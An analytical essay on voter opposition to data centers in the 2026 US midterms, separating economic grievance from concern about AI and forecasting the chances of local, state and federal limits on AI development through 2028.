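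In the one comparison between Democrats, however, those who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis of campaign advertising cited by the libertarian magazine *Reason*. *Reason* suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats could not stand out by opposing them. The analysis can't separate the effect of the ads from the kind of race in which candidates used them. A Democrat in a conservative district has good reason to talk about data centers, an issue that unites the parties, rather than Trump, and would probably have received fewer votes than other Democrats whatever the ads said.

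### What 41 local votes measured

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that the election reference site Ballotpedia counted 41 votes on data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that favored data centers, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception to this pattern was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Ohio held 21 of the votes and Illinois seven. Six earlier local votes in 2026 also favored limits, and Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled more votes for December.

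Lundry counts 46 wins for the restricting side out of 47 measures, using a tracker he built, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The tracker includes any measure whose question is about data centers, as well as voter-approval rules written to stop a data center. At least three of the six extra measures are in Maine, where Lundry counts seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia lists four measures of any kind. Ballotpedia's list also includes some doubtful cases, such as a Kansas measure that, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), prohibited a type of battery storage system. In both counts, the side opposing data centers lost once.

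Across the 47 measures, the side favoring restrictions won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Its average share varied with the ballot question.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
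| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rules of procedure that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, on financial guarantees in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87%. Harwood's measure was a procedural rule that only 430 people voted on, so its defeat is weak evidence that anyone there wants a data center. Without it, the average for procedural rules is 57%. Voters who object to data centers may not realize that a question about hearings and zoning concerns data centers, or may dislike new rules for other kinds of building.

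Ballot measures have a selection problem because they happen only where residents have already organized or a council wants something built. In Wilmington, for example, opponents gathered signatures to put the rezonings on the ballot. The results might therefore exaggerate opposition in the country as a whole, but the 73% is close to the 76% of exit poll respondents who said they opposed a data center in their own community. Opposition to a hypothetical data center thus seems to persist when the vote has consequences.

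Support for restricting data centers also crosses party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the *Newsweek* webinar that the places that passed restrictions showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans. He didn't present precinct data, but the largest margins support his claim. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% voted for restrictions. If a party's supporters made up 40% of the voters there and cast all the votes against, then (40 − 12) / 40 = 70% of them still voted for restrictions. The same calculation for Alhambra, California, where 83% voted to keep a ban in place, gives at least 57%. Where the vote was closer, researchers would need precinct returns to see whether support for restrictions was lower in precincts that Trump had won.

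Voters' reasons are as mixed in a ballot measure as in a candidate race. TrueDot found that 28% of voters said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. In Wilmington and in Ashville, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn their councils' decisions. Some may have opposed the data centers and others the way the councils had approved them. Wilmington's voters rejected the rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

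### How far opposition to a data center is opposition to AI

Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026, from 49% in a poll early in the year to 61% in the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers near people's homes rose in every political group after January. Opinion also became more polarized, according to *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026). President Trump praised data centers throughout the campaign, and some Democrats may have turned against them because of him. Americans also became much more worried about gasoline prices during those months, so the timing of the increase doesn't separate concern about AI from general economic discontent.

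Polls can separate opposition to data centers from opposition to AI by varying the location, because an objection to AI itself should not depend on where a company builds. Lundry describes a Stockton University poll that asked New Jersey voters about data centers nationally, in their state and in their own town. Nationally, 40% supported them and 40% opposed them. Opposition rose to 52% for New Jersey and 65% for the voters' own town. At least 25 points of the local opposition therefore came from how close the data centers would be. The other 40 points could include objections to AI, to data centers' use of power and water anywhere, and to the companies.

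Trump's most committed supporters also distinguish between AI development and nearby data centers. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, and 27% favored a pause. But 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one, so at least 13% opposed a nearby data center without wanting a pause. Among all voters, 63% opposed a nearby data center and 13% supported one.

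Another approach is to ask about data centers without mentioning AI. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) described data centers as powering high-speed internet for uses such as remote work, telehealth and streaming, and found 49% in favor of one in their community and 40% opposed. In the same month, Gallup found seven in ten Americans opposed to an AI data center in their community, according to *Newsweek*. Napolitan's question also listed benefits, which would make almost any building more attractive, so the gap of about 30 points in opposition is not a measure of hostility to AI. An experiment that randomly added "AI" to an otherwise identical question would show how much of the gap comes from the technology.

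People's stated reasons for opposing data centers are mostly about the effects of the buildings themselves. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the top worry at 23%, followed by harm from AI and strain on the power grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. In August, University of Massachusetts researchers let 1,000 adults explain their opposition in their own words. The researchers report in Talking Points Memo that 28% raised environmental harm and 15% quality of life. These categories may overlap, since one quoted answer complains about noise, energy and the look of the site together. Harvard's Salata Institute (2026) found that people's expectations about quality of life in their community affected support more than any other single factor, including fears about electricity prices.

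Environmental worry is partly about AI. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that in September 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, with Democrats driving much of the increase. This concern is specific to AI because it would change if AI used less power and water. But it differs from fear of what AI might do to jobs or privacy, and more efficient computers could reduce it.

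Some hostility to AI carries over to data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described them as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works," and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Some remained largely unpersuaded when told that data centers also run services such as GPS and Netflix. Persily thought that broader worries about AI affected how people saw the facilities, though he didn't consider complaints about bills and water irrational. Focus groups can't measure how many voters share these feelings. TrueDot's 15% is the best available figure for people whose main objection is to AI itself, but it excludes those who gave AI as a second or third reason.

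Most voters also don't want a blanket ban. In July, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from ARI, an advocacy group, asked 2,202 registered voters to choose among three views of data centers. It found that 14% thought communities should support their construction, 42% saw benefits but wanted companies to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules, and 29% thought the costs outweighed the benefits and communities should limit construction. The middle option was easy to choose because it offered both benefits and protection. Still, the local votes allowed only a yes or no, and some people who voted no might have accepted a data center under stricter conditions.

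### Who gets the blame for electricity bills

Opposition to data centers is hardest to tell apart from discontent about prices when it concerns electricity bills. Lundry argues that a data center is the one part of the squeeze on household budgets that people can see and vote against. He cites Consumer Reports figures showing that about 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electric bill had gone up, and that one in five Americans had cut back on groceries to pay their electric bill. *Reason* likewise argues that data centers feed general anger about higher prices.

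People don't mainly blame data centers for past increases in their electricity bills. Cygnal's *New Politics of Power* (2026), a survey of 1,500 likely voters, found that 38% blamed utilities first for rising bills. Yet 76% of Texas voters in a University of Houston poll expected a new data center nearby to raise their bill. The two results are compatible because the first is about past increases and the second is about future ones. People can also blame different parties for the same increase. If a utility raises its rates to pay for power lines that a data center needs, one customer may blame the utility and another the data center.

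Whether data centers raise electricity bills depends on how much new equipment they need and who pays for it. A utility spreads its fixed costs, such as lines and power plants, over the electricity it sells.

| | Fixed costs a year | Sales (million kWh) | Fixed cost per kWh |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the data center | $100 million | 1,000 | 10 cents |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $100 million | 1,250 | 8 cents |
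| Data center needs new lines and plants | $150 million | 1,250 | 12 cents |

A household that uses 10,000 kWh a year would pay $200 less in the second row than in the first, and $200 more in the third. The data center raises other customers' rates only if it adds more than $25 million to fixed costs, because it also increases electricity sales by a quarter. If the utility made the data center pay the extra $50 million on top of the usual rate, other customers' rate would fall to 8 cents even in the third row. Voters like this policy best. Cygnal found that 86% supported laws to make AI data centers pay for their own grid expansion, but only 25% were confident that companies would keep their promises under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

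A bill doesn't separate these causes. If the price of natural gas added another cent per kWh in the same year, the household would see a rise of 3 cents and could attribute all of it to the data center, to gas or to the utility. An economist has to estimate what the price would have been without the data center, and comparing places with and without data centers may give the wrong answer. If companies build where power is already cheap and plentiful, data centers will look harmless because prices there are low. If they build where the population is also growing fast, the data centers may be blamed for power lines that the utility would have needed anyway.

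Timing also complicates the comparison because utilities usually recover the cost of equipment over many years. This year's bill reflects storms, repairs and construction from long before the AI boom, and today's construction will show up in future bills. Texans who expect a new data center to raise their bills could be right even if data centers caused none of the increases so far. Voters are deciding before the money has been spent, so economists can't yet measure that effect.

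Anger about electricity bills also doesn't reliably help the candidate who campaigns against the cause of high bills. In New Jersey's 2025 election for governor, Good Morning America (2025) reported that about six in ten voters called electricity costs a major problem where they lived, and that those voters split roughly evenly between the Democrat Mikie Sherrill, who won, and the Republican Jack Ciattarelli. Voters who called property taxes a major problem also split about evenly, while those who didn't voted heavily for Sherrill. Ciattarelli won nearly six in ten voters who rated the state's economy as not so good or poor. Democrats already held the governorship, so this looks like ordinary discontent with the party in charge, with electricity as one of several complaints.

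### Whether support for AI cost incumbents their seats

*Newsweek* used votes and public statements to score every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The day after the election, it reported that the lawmakers most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose, and that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans it counted (87%) were boosters. Its Senate figure is inconsistent, since it gives two of five defeated Republicans as 60%, which would be three. The third seems to be Darlene Graham of South Carolina, who counts because she received large donations from the industry, not because of her score.

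Assessing the risk of being a booster requires comparing the 87% with the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. In a hypothetical example, 15 of 200 House Republicans lost.

| Boosters among the 185 winners | Boosters who lost | Others who lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| 160 | 13 of 173 (7.5%) | 2 of 27 (7.4%) |
| 93 | 13 of 106 (12.3%) | 2 of 94 (2.1%) |

Boosters were no more likely to lose than anyone else in the first row and almost six times as likely in the second, although *Newsweek*'s count is the same in both. There is reason to think the real figure is closer to the first row, because congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers, which *Newsweek* calls "Lean Booster," compared with 1.97 for Democrats.

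Fifteen defeats are also too few to rule out chance. If 70% of all House Republicans were boosters and the losers were a random draw, 13 or more of the 15 would be boosters about 13% of the time. If 60% were, that would happen about 3% of the time.

The losers were not a random sample, though. A national shift of 8 points in the margin defeats most Republicans who won by less than 8 points last time, whatever they think about AI. If boosters were more common in closely divided districts, perhaps because those are often suburban areas with many technology workers, they would lose more often even if voters didn't care about their scores. The scores may also be a proxy for loyalty to Trump, who made support for data centers part of his program. Voters who rejected a Republican for being loyal to Trump would then appear to be punishing a booster.

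An incumbent's risk of losing affects both the donations they receive and the positions they take. Graham took in $4.5 million from the AI industry before losing to a Democrat whose ads called her "Data Center Darline." Donors often spend most where a friendly incumbent is in trouble, so large donations can be correlated with defeat without causing it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser at the webinar. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. If the incumbents most at risk stopped supporting AI before the election, a simple comparison would understate how much that support hurt the others.

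A fairer test would use vote shares instead of seats, because a seat changes hands only if the race is close:

change in vote share = national swing + (b × AI score) + (c × district and candidate traits) + everything else

Here b is the number of points an incumbent loses for each step up the five-point scale, after adjusting for factors such as the previous margin, education levels, campaign spending and how often the member votes with Trump. The estimate would use every House Republican who ran again, which gives far more information than using only the 15 who lost. A placebo test could apply the same formula to changes in vote share between 2022 and 2024, when hardly any campaigns were about data centers.

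## Forecasting political limits on AI development

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, after a campaign in which many of them promised to restrict data centers. Voters' support for those restrictions in 2028 will depend on why they want them now. Anger about the economy should hurt whoever governs and fade when the economy recovers, while concern about AI should grow as AI spreads.

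These explanations matter for forecasting political constraints, meaning laws, local refusals, vetoes or credible electoral threats that slow or limit AI development.

### What each explanation predicts for 2027 and 2028

Both kinds of discontent start from a high level. In Gallup's 2026 survey on personal finances, a record 55% of Americans said their financial situation was getting worse, according to GlobeSt's *Gallup Finds Financial Hardship Affecting Majority of US Households* (2026). The share who named energy costs as a top financial problem for their family rose 10 points in a year to 13%, the highest since 2008. Pew's *Americans’ evaluations of the economy remain negative* (Oliphant, 2026) reports that views of the economy were still negative in July.

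Worry about AI was rising too. Saad (2026) found in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% held this view in October.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if the economy recovers by 2028 while AI keeps spreading. The thresholds are rough, but polls and election returns could show which column is more accurate.

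| Measure | Latest | If opposition is mainly economic | If opposition is mainly AI-specific |
|---|---:|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% | 47% or lower | 50% or higher |
| Workers who fear technology will make their job obsolete (Gallup) | 27% | Back toward 20% | Above 27% |
| Average vote to restrict data centers in local measures | 73% | Below 60% | About 70% or higher |
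| Who loses support | Mostly Republicans | Whoever governs, whatever their record on AI | Supporters of AI in both parties |

Those predictions apply only to a recovery. If the economy gets worse while AI spreads quickly, opposition should rise under either explanation, so a rise would not help to choose between them. A recession in which companies cut back on AI would help, because opposition should then rise if its cause is economic and level off if its cause is AI.

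The last row is the hardest to check. Discontent with the economy usually hurts the president's party, so it would mostly hurt Republicans in 2028. The Democratic governors who take office in 2027 offer a better test. If prices stay high and voters turn against these governors equally, whether or not they have restricted data centers, the anger is probably about prices. Most of these governors won't face voters again until 2030, so researchers would have to use approval ratings.

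### From grievance to constraint

A grievance usually becomes a limit on AI development in four steps. Enough people have to want limits and care enough to act. A party or candidate has to take up the cause, and an institution with the power to impose limits has to impose them.

Most polls on AI measure only whether people want limits, and a majority already does. Getting voters to prioritize those limits or act on them is harder. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in late October 2026. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on AI, but only 3% did.

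A forecaster can estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply them. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 90% chance that most Americans still want federal limits on AI development in 2028, a 40% chance that they then care enough to vote on it, a 70% chance that a party makes it a priority and a 10% chance that a bill becomes law despite the president's opposition. The chance of a federal limit is

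0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 2.5%

Doubling the chance that voters care raises the probability of federal limits only to 5%. With a president who would sign the bill, the last figure in the estimate might be 50%, which would raise the probability to about 13%. Much of the uncertainty about federal limits therefore has little to do with public opinion.

Some constraints don't require every step of the usual political process. A local ballot measure doesn't need a party's support, and it needs far fewer concerned voters than a race for Congress does. Politicians who fear losing may also change their positions before any law passes. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium on data centers, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent and won the governorship, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). In Utah, a dispute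 over a proposed data center helped unseat the president of the state Senate and two county commissioners.

### What parties say about AI and work

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether parties are taking up the cause. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Keyword searches in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might be about AI, and a language model classified which of these linked AI to work. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8% of a sample of 538 speeches.

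Only 5,317 speeches, or about 0.35%, were about AI and work, but that share tripled from about 0.19% in 2023 to 0.57% in early 2026. These two estimates come from multiplying the share of all speeches that were possibly about AI, which rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, by the share of those that mentioned work, which rose from 18.0% to 33.8%.

Chueri and Törnberg also sorted the policies that speakers proposed. Enablement and investment, such as subsidies and infrastructure, made up 55.2% of the proposals, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers 2.3%. The regulation category includes both bans and rules giving workers a say in how employers use AI, so fewer than 21.8% of the proposals were for slowing AI down.

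Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI was a threat or an opportunity. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described it as a threat to work. Among radical-right, conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties, 80% to 86% of such speeches mentioned opportunity, and about a third mentioned threat. Social democrats mentioned both about equally often but mostly proposed enablement. Greens split evenly between enablement and regulation.

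Studies of robots found that workers exposed to automation tend to vote for radical-right parties. If AI has the same effect, it will bring more votes to parties that want to speed up its adoption, so a forecaster who treats gains for populists as a sign of coming limits on AI could get the direction of policy wrong.

Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, even after adjusting for party family, country and year. They don't claim that taking office changes a party's views, but if it does, some of the Democrats who won in 2026 will soften their positions on AI.

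The study is less useful for American forecasts because it ends before the midterm campaign and counts only speeches about work. It would exclude a speech about data centers raising electricity bills, although those bills were a leading complaint in 2026. Legislators may also say little about compensation because few workers have lost jobs to AI so far.

Incumbency may also explain why the two American parties are diverging on AI. Leicht's *AI & Jobs*, an essay on the politics of automation, argues that Republicans can't credibly campaign against a technology whose growth they have overseen, and would lose technology donors if they tried. Democrats have more to gain, because AI threatens mostly young, urban office workers, who tend to vote for them. Leicht expects Republicans to emphasize the blue-collar jobs that come from building AI infrastructure, and doubts that job losses will lead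 to strong regulation. The Republican message now looks weaker, because that infrastructure is data centers, which most Republicans don't want nearby.

### Where each kind of limit stands

| Kind of limit | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local refusals | Voters, city councils, county boards | Spreading; the side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local votes in November |
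| State rules | Legislatures and governors | New York has a one-year pause; other states are debating rules |
| Federal law | Congress and the president | Competing bills, with a veto likely for strict ones |
| Limits on AI research | Congress and the president | A bill to ban superintelligence, with little chance of passing soon |

State legislation on data centers has changed quickly. Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) compares two sets of data center bills, mostly from state legislatures. About 32% of the 308 bills in the older set proposed creating or increasing incentives to build data centers, compared with 11% of the 473 bills from the 2026 sessions. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, and introducing a bill is weak evidence that it will pass, but the drop is large.

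On June 4, New York's legislature became the first in the country to approve a moratorium on new large data centers, set to last one year (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year pause by executive order. The industry feared that other Democrats would copy her (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). By December, lawmakers were urging her to sign stricter rules (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*).

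The election has not yet produced many new laws elsewhere. In Illinois, where voters backed limits in several local measures, talks on the POWER Act, a data center bill, stalled in the legislature's first session after the election (Dougherty, 2026, *Data center inaction*). Lawmakers now hope for a deal before the new legislature takes over. In Washington, Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter data center regulation in December, while environmental justice groups wanted a moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

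More limits may follow in 2027. KSL cites a Data Center Watch count of 34 winning candidates for governor, of whom 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers and 12 support bans or moratoriums. Data Center Watch is a project of an AI security consultancy. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Nevada, where many companies want to build data centers.

How much state limits slow AI depends on where they apply, because companies can build elsewhere. If 20% of planned computing capacity is in states that pause construction, and companies move three quarters of it to other states a year late, the pause cancels 5% of planned capacity and delays 15%. The same pause in states with 60% of planned capacity would cancel more than three times as much, because companies would have fewer other places to build.

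Democrats in Congress disagree about how far to go in regulating data centers. Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have required states to consider standards for who pays data centers' electricity costs, after their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless." *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) lists stronger bills. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause, and the GRID Act would keep new ones that need at least 20 megawatts off the grid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting construction of new AI data centers.

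President Trump can veto any of these until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favor lighter rules. But Congress could attach limits to a spending or defense bill that the president wants to sign.

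A federal law might also loosen constraints by overriding state AI laws. In June, a House Democrat and a House Republican released a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Forecasters should therefore ask separately whether Congress will pass an AI law and whether it will be stricter than existing state laws.

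Limits on AI research are the furthest from becoming law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw building or deploying AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty."

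Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The bill will expire when that Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic majority would make a hearing or a vote more likely, but it would not make the president more likely to sign the bill. Hostility to data centers may not help the bill much, since many voters who dislike them worry about utility bills, noise or water, which banning superintelligence would not fix.

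### How long past grievances took

Trade with China shows how slowly a national grievance can become national policy. American imports from China were already growing fast in the 1990s, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The House passed a bill against China's undervalued currency in September 2010, by 348 votes to 79, and the Senate passed its own version in October 2011, but neither chamber took up the other's bill. Broad tariffs on Chinese goods began only in July 2018, more than 16 years after China joined.

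President Trump imposed those tariffs without a new law, using powers that Congress had given the president in the Trade Act of 1974. The long delay therefore ended when a president who wanted tariffs took office, so forecasters should watch who wins the presidency in 2028 as closely as polls about AI.

The 2018 tariffs took effect during a boom, when unemployment was about 4%, and President Biden kept them and raised some in 2024. Trade shocks had changed only a modest share of votes, but the tariffs they helped produce outlasted the hardship. An economic recovery before 2028 might therefore reduce support for new limits on AI but leave existing ones in place.

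Opposition to nuclear power produced local and state limits much sooner. In June 1976, California voters rejected a ballot measure against nuclear plants by about two to one. But the legislature had just passed laws that blocked new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, and those laws are still in force. Nationwide, utilities canceled more than 100 reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s. Public opposition was one reason, along with rising construction costs, high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. Historians have to separate the effect of public opposition from these economic causes, much as pollsters have to separate grievances about AI from general economic discontent.

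Local refusal could also stop a finished nuclear plant. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no evacuation plan could protect people living near the new Shoreham reactor, and refused to take part in one. The utility agreed in 1989 to close the plant, before it ever ran commercially.

California's law also shows how states might get around federal rules on AI. In 1983, the US Supreme Court ruled that only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but let California block them for economic reasons. If Congress overrides state laws on AI safety, states may still be able to block data centers because of their effect on electricity prices. Voters who mainly fear AI would then get the limits they want through a law about electricity prices.

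Germany took longer to limit nuclear power but went further. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975. The Green Party, which grew partly out of the antinuclear movement, joined the national government in 1998, and a law to phase out nuclear power followed in 2002, 27 years after Wyhl. The last reactors closed in April 2023.

These cases suggest that local limits can come within a few years, while national ones take decades. If a national limit takes 17 to 27 years on average, and is equally likely in every year, the chance of one in any two-year period is about 7% to 11%. That is probably too high for AI in 2027 and 2028, because these grievances are remembered partly for having succeeded, and a president hostile to limits makes the near term harder than average. However, AI could move much faster than trade or nuclear power did. New York paused large data centers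 less than four years after ChatGPT came out.

A fair base rate would include cases in which public fears faded. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some gene-splicing research at Harvard and MIT. It allowed the work under safety rules in February 1977, and the city later became a center of the biotechnology industry. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to a direct limit on AI research.

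### A conditional forecast

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome in each of several possible futures. The outcome in this example is that at least five states have statewide pauses on large data centers at the end of 2028. All the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recession and a 70% chance of a recovery. Fast displacement, in which AI visibly eliminates jobs across the country, has a 50% chance in a recession and a 30% chance in a recovery. It is more likely in a recession because a downturn may push companies to automate, and job losses from AI could help cause a recession. The last two columns give the chance of at least five state pauses according to two forecasters, one who thinks opposition is mainly economic and one who thinks it is mainly about AI.

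| Future | Probability | Forecaster who thinks opposition is economic | Forecaster who thinks it is about AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recession, fast displacement | 15% | 60% | 70% |
| Recession, slow displacement | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| Recovery, fast displacement | 21% | 15% | 60% |
| Recovery, slow displacement | 49% | 10% | 20% |
| Overall | 100% | 25% | 37% |

Each overall figure is an average weighted by the probabilities of the four futures. For the economic explanation it is

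(0.15 × 60) + (0.15 × 50) + (0.21 × 15) + (0.49 × 10) ≈ 25%

The two forecasters differ by only 12 points overall, but by 45 points if the economy recovers while AI displaces many workers. Comparing their overall forecasts would hide most of their disagreement.

A forecaster who misreads the cause of opposition to AI will misjudge how much a change in the economy matters. If the economy recovers, a forecaster who blames the economy cuts the estimated chance of at least five state pauses from 25% to about 12%, while one who blames AI cuts it only from 37% to 32%. If opposition is really about AI, the first forecaster will tell a company that the trouble is passing when the chance is still about 32%. In a recession, the first forecaster's estimate rises to 55% and the second's to 48%. If opposition is really economic, the second forecaster then underestimates the risk somewhat, and by much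 more if displacement is slow, estimating 25% when the chance is 50%.

A forecaster who can't decide between the explanations can start by giving each a 50% chance and update as evidence arrives. Suppose the economy recovers in 2027, and polls show that concern about AI has not fallen. If that result had a 20% chance under the economic explanation and an 80% chance under the AI explanation, the forecaster should now give the AI explanation an 80% chance. The forecast becomes

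(0.8 × 32) + (0.2 × 12) = 28%

Without the poll result, the forecast would have been 22%. Concern about AI in the same survey can therefore affect a forecast even though it is not direct evidence of what state governments will do.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have tended to overestimate how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted what would happen in 2025. One question asked what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.45% in 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the result was about 0.625%, so forecasters expected an increase about nine times larger than the actual one. Some who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and safety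 worries to raise the share.

The forecasting platform Metaculus did somewhat better on the same question, estimating 1.15% (*What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*). The same survey takers also underestimated the annual revenue of the leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion. They expected too little commercial growth and too much public concern, which should make people cautious about assuming that concern will rise as AI spreads.

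In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), 136 forecasters predicted that 19.3% of Americans would name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028. The figure was below 0.5% in July 2026, so it would have to rise about fortyfold in 18 months. If the forecast is too high by the same factor as the survey takers' was for 2025, the actual figure would be about 6%. This correction is crude, but even 6% would make AI far more salient than it is today.

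Experts have done better at predicting that Congress would not act. The legal research group LawAI predicted that a late 2025 attempt to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill would probably fail. It did, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, as had a similar effort that summer. In September 2026, News From The States predicted in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* that Congress would do little about AI before the midterms. Predicting that Congress will do nothing is usually safe, so correct forecasts of this kind don't show that experts can predict when it will act.

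A Carnegie Endowment review of earlier technologies (2025) found that major federal laws overriding state laws have typically had support from both parties. The best time to pass them seems to be after conflicting state laws have multiplied but before those laws are entrenched. If so, new state limits on data centers and AI in 2027 would be evidence of a growing backlash and would also make a federal override more likely.

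Smith links a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares after the midterms to the new political landscape, but KSL also describes worries that construction might slow because borrowing was getting more expensive. Either explanation would fit the fall in share prices, so the sell-off is weak evidence of how much regulation investors expect.

### Whether the backlash will last

The case that it will fade rests partly on how politicians change once they govern. Tim Profeta of Duke University told Edwards that new Democratic leaders might pause data centers at first, but would probably look for ways to build them responsibly, as the governors of Virginia and New Jersey have done. Hochul chose a temporary pause, and Illinois has yet to agree on a law. Companies are also making concessions. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to communities near its data centers and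 asked for clear rules for the industry, according to KSL. If companies pay for the power lines and plants they need, the most common complaint about data centers may become much less persuasive.

Timing may also work against new federal limits. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* argues that the best time to pass AI policy starts right after the midterms and ends before the presidential primaries. Bills that fail in 2027 would have to wait until 2029, when voters may have moved on to other issues.

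The backlash could last because AI keeps spreading and Democrats now have reasons to oppose it. They control more state governments, their voters hold many of the most exposed jobs, and a presidential primary in 2028 will reward candidates who stand out. Policies can also long outlast the politics that produced them, as tariffs on China and California's nuclear law did. Concern about AI has held steady in Pew's polls since 2023, while Americans' ratings of the economy improved and then worsened.

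That stability is the best available reason to expect concern about AI to outlast an economic recovery, though it was observed in a period without a recession or mass job displacement. Opposition to data centers may not last as long, because much of it is about bills and neighborhoods. State and local limits on data centers will probably spread in 2027, since so many new officials have promised them. Those limits may then weaken if companies cover the costs, even if people become more afraid of AI. Federal limits on AI research before 2029 are unlikely under either explanation, unless a serious accident or sudden job losses change the president's mind.
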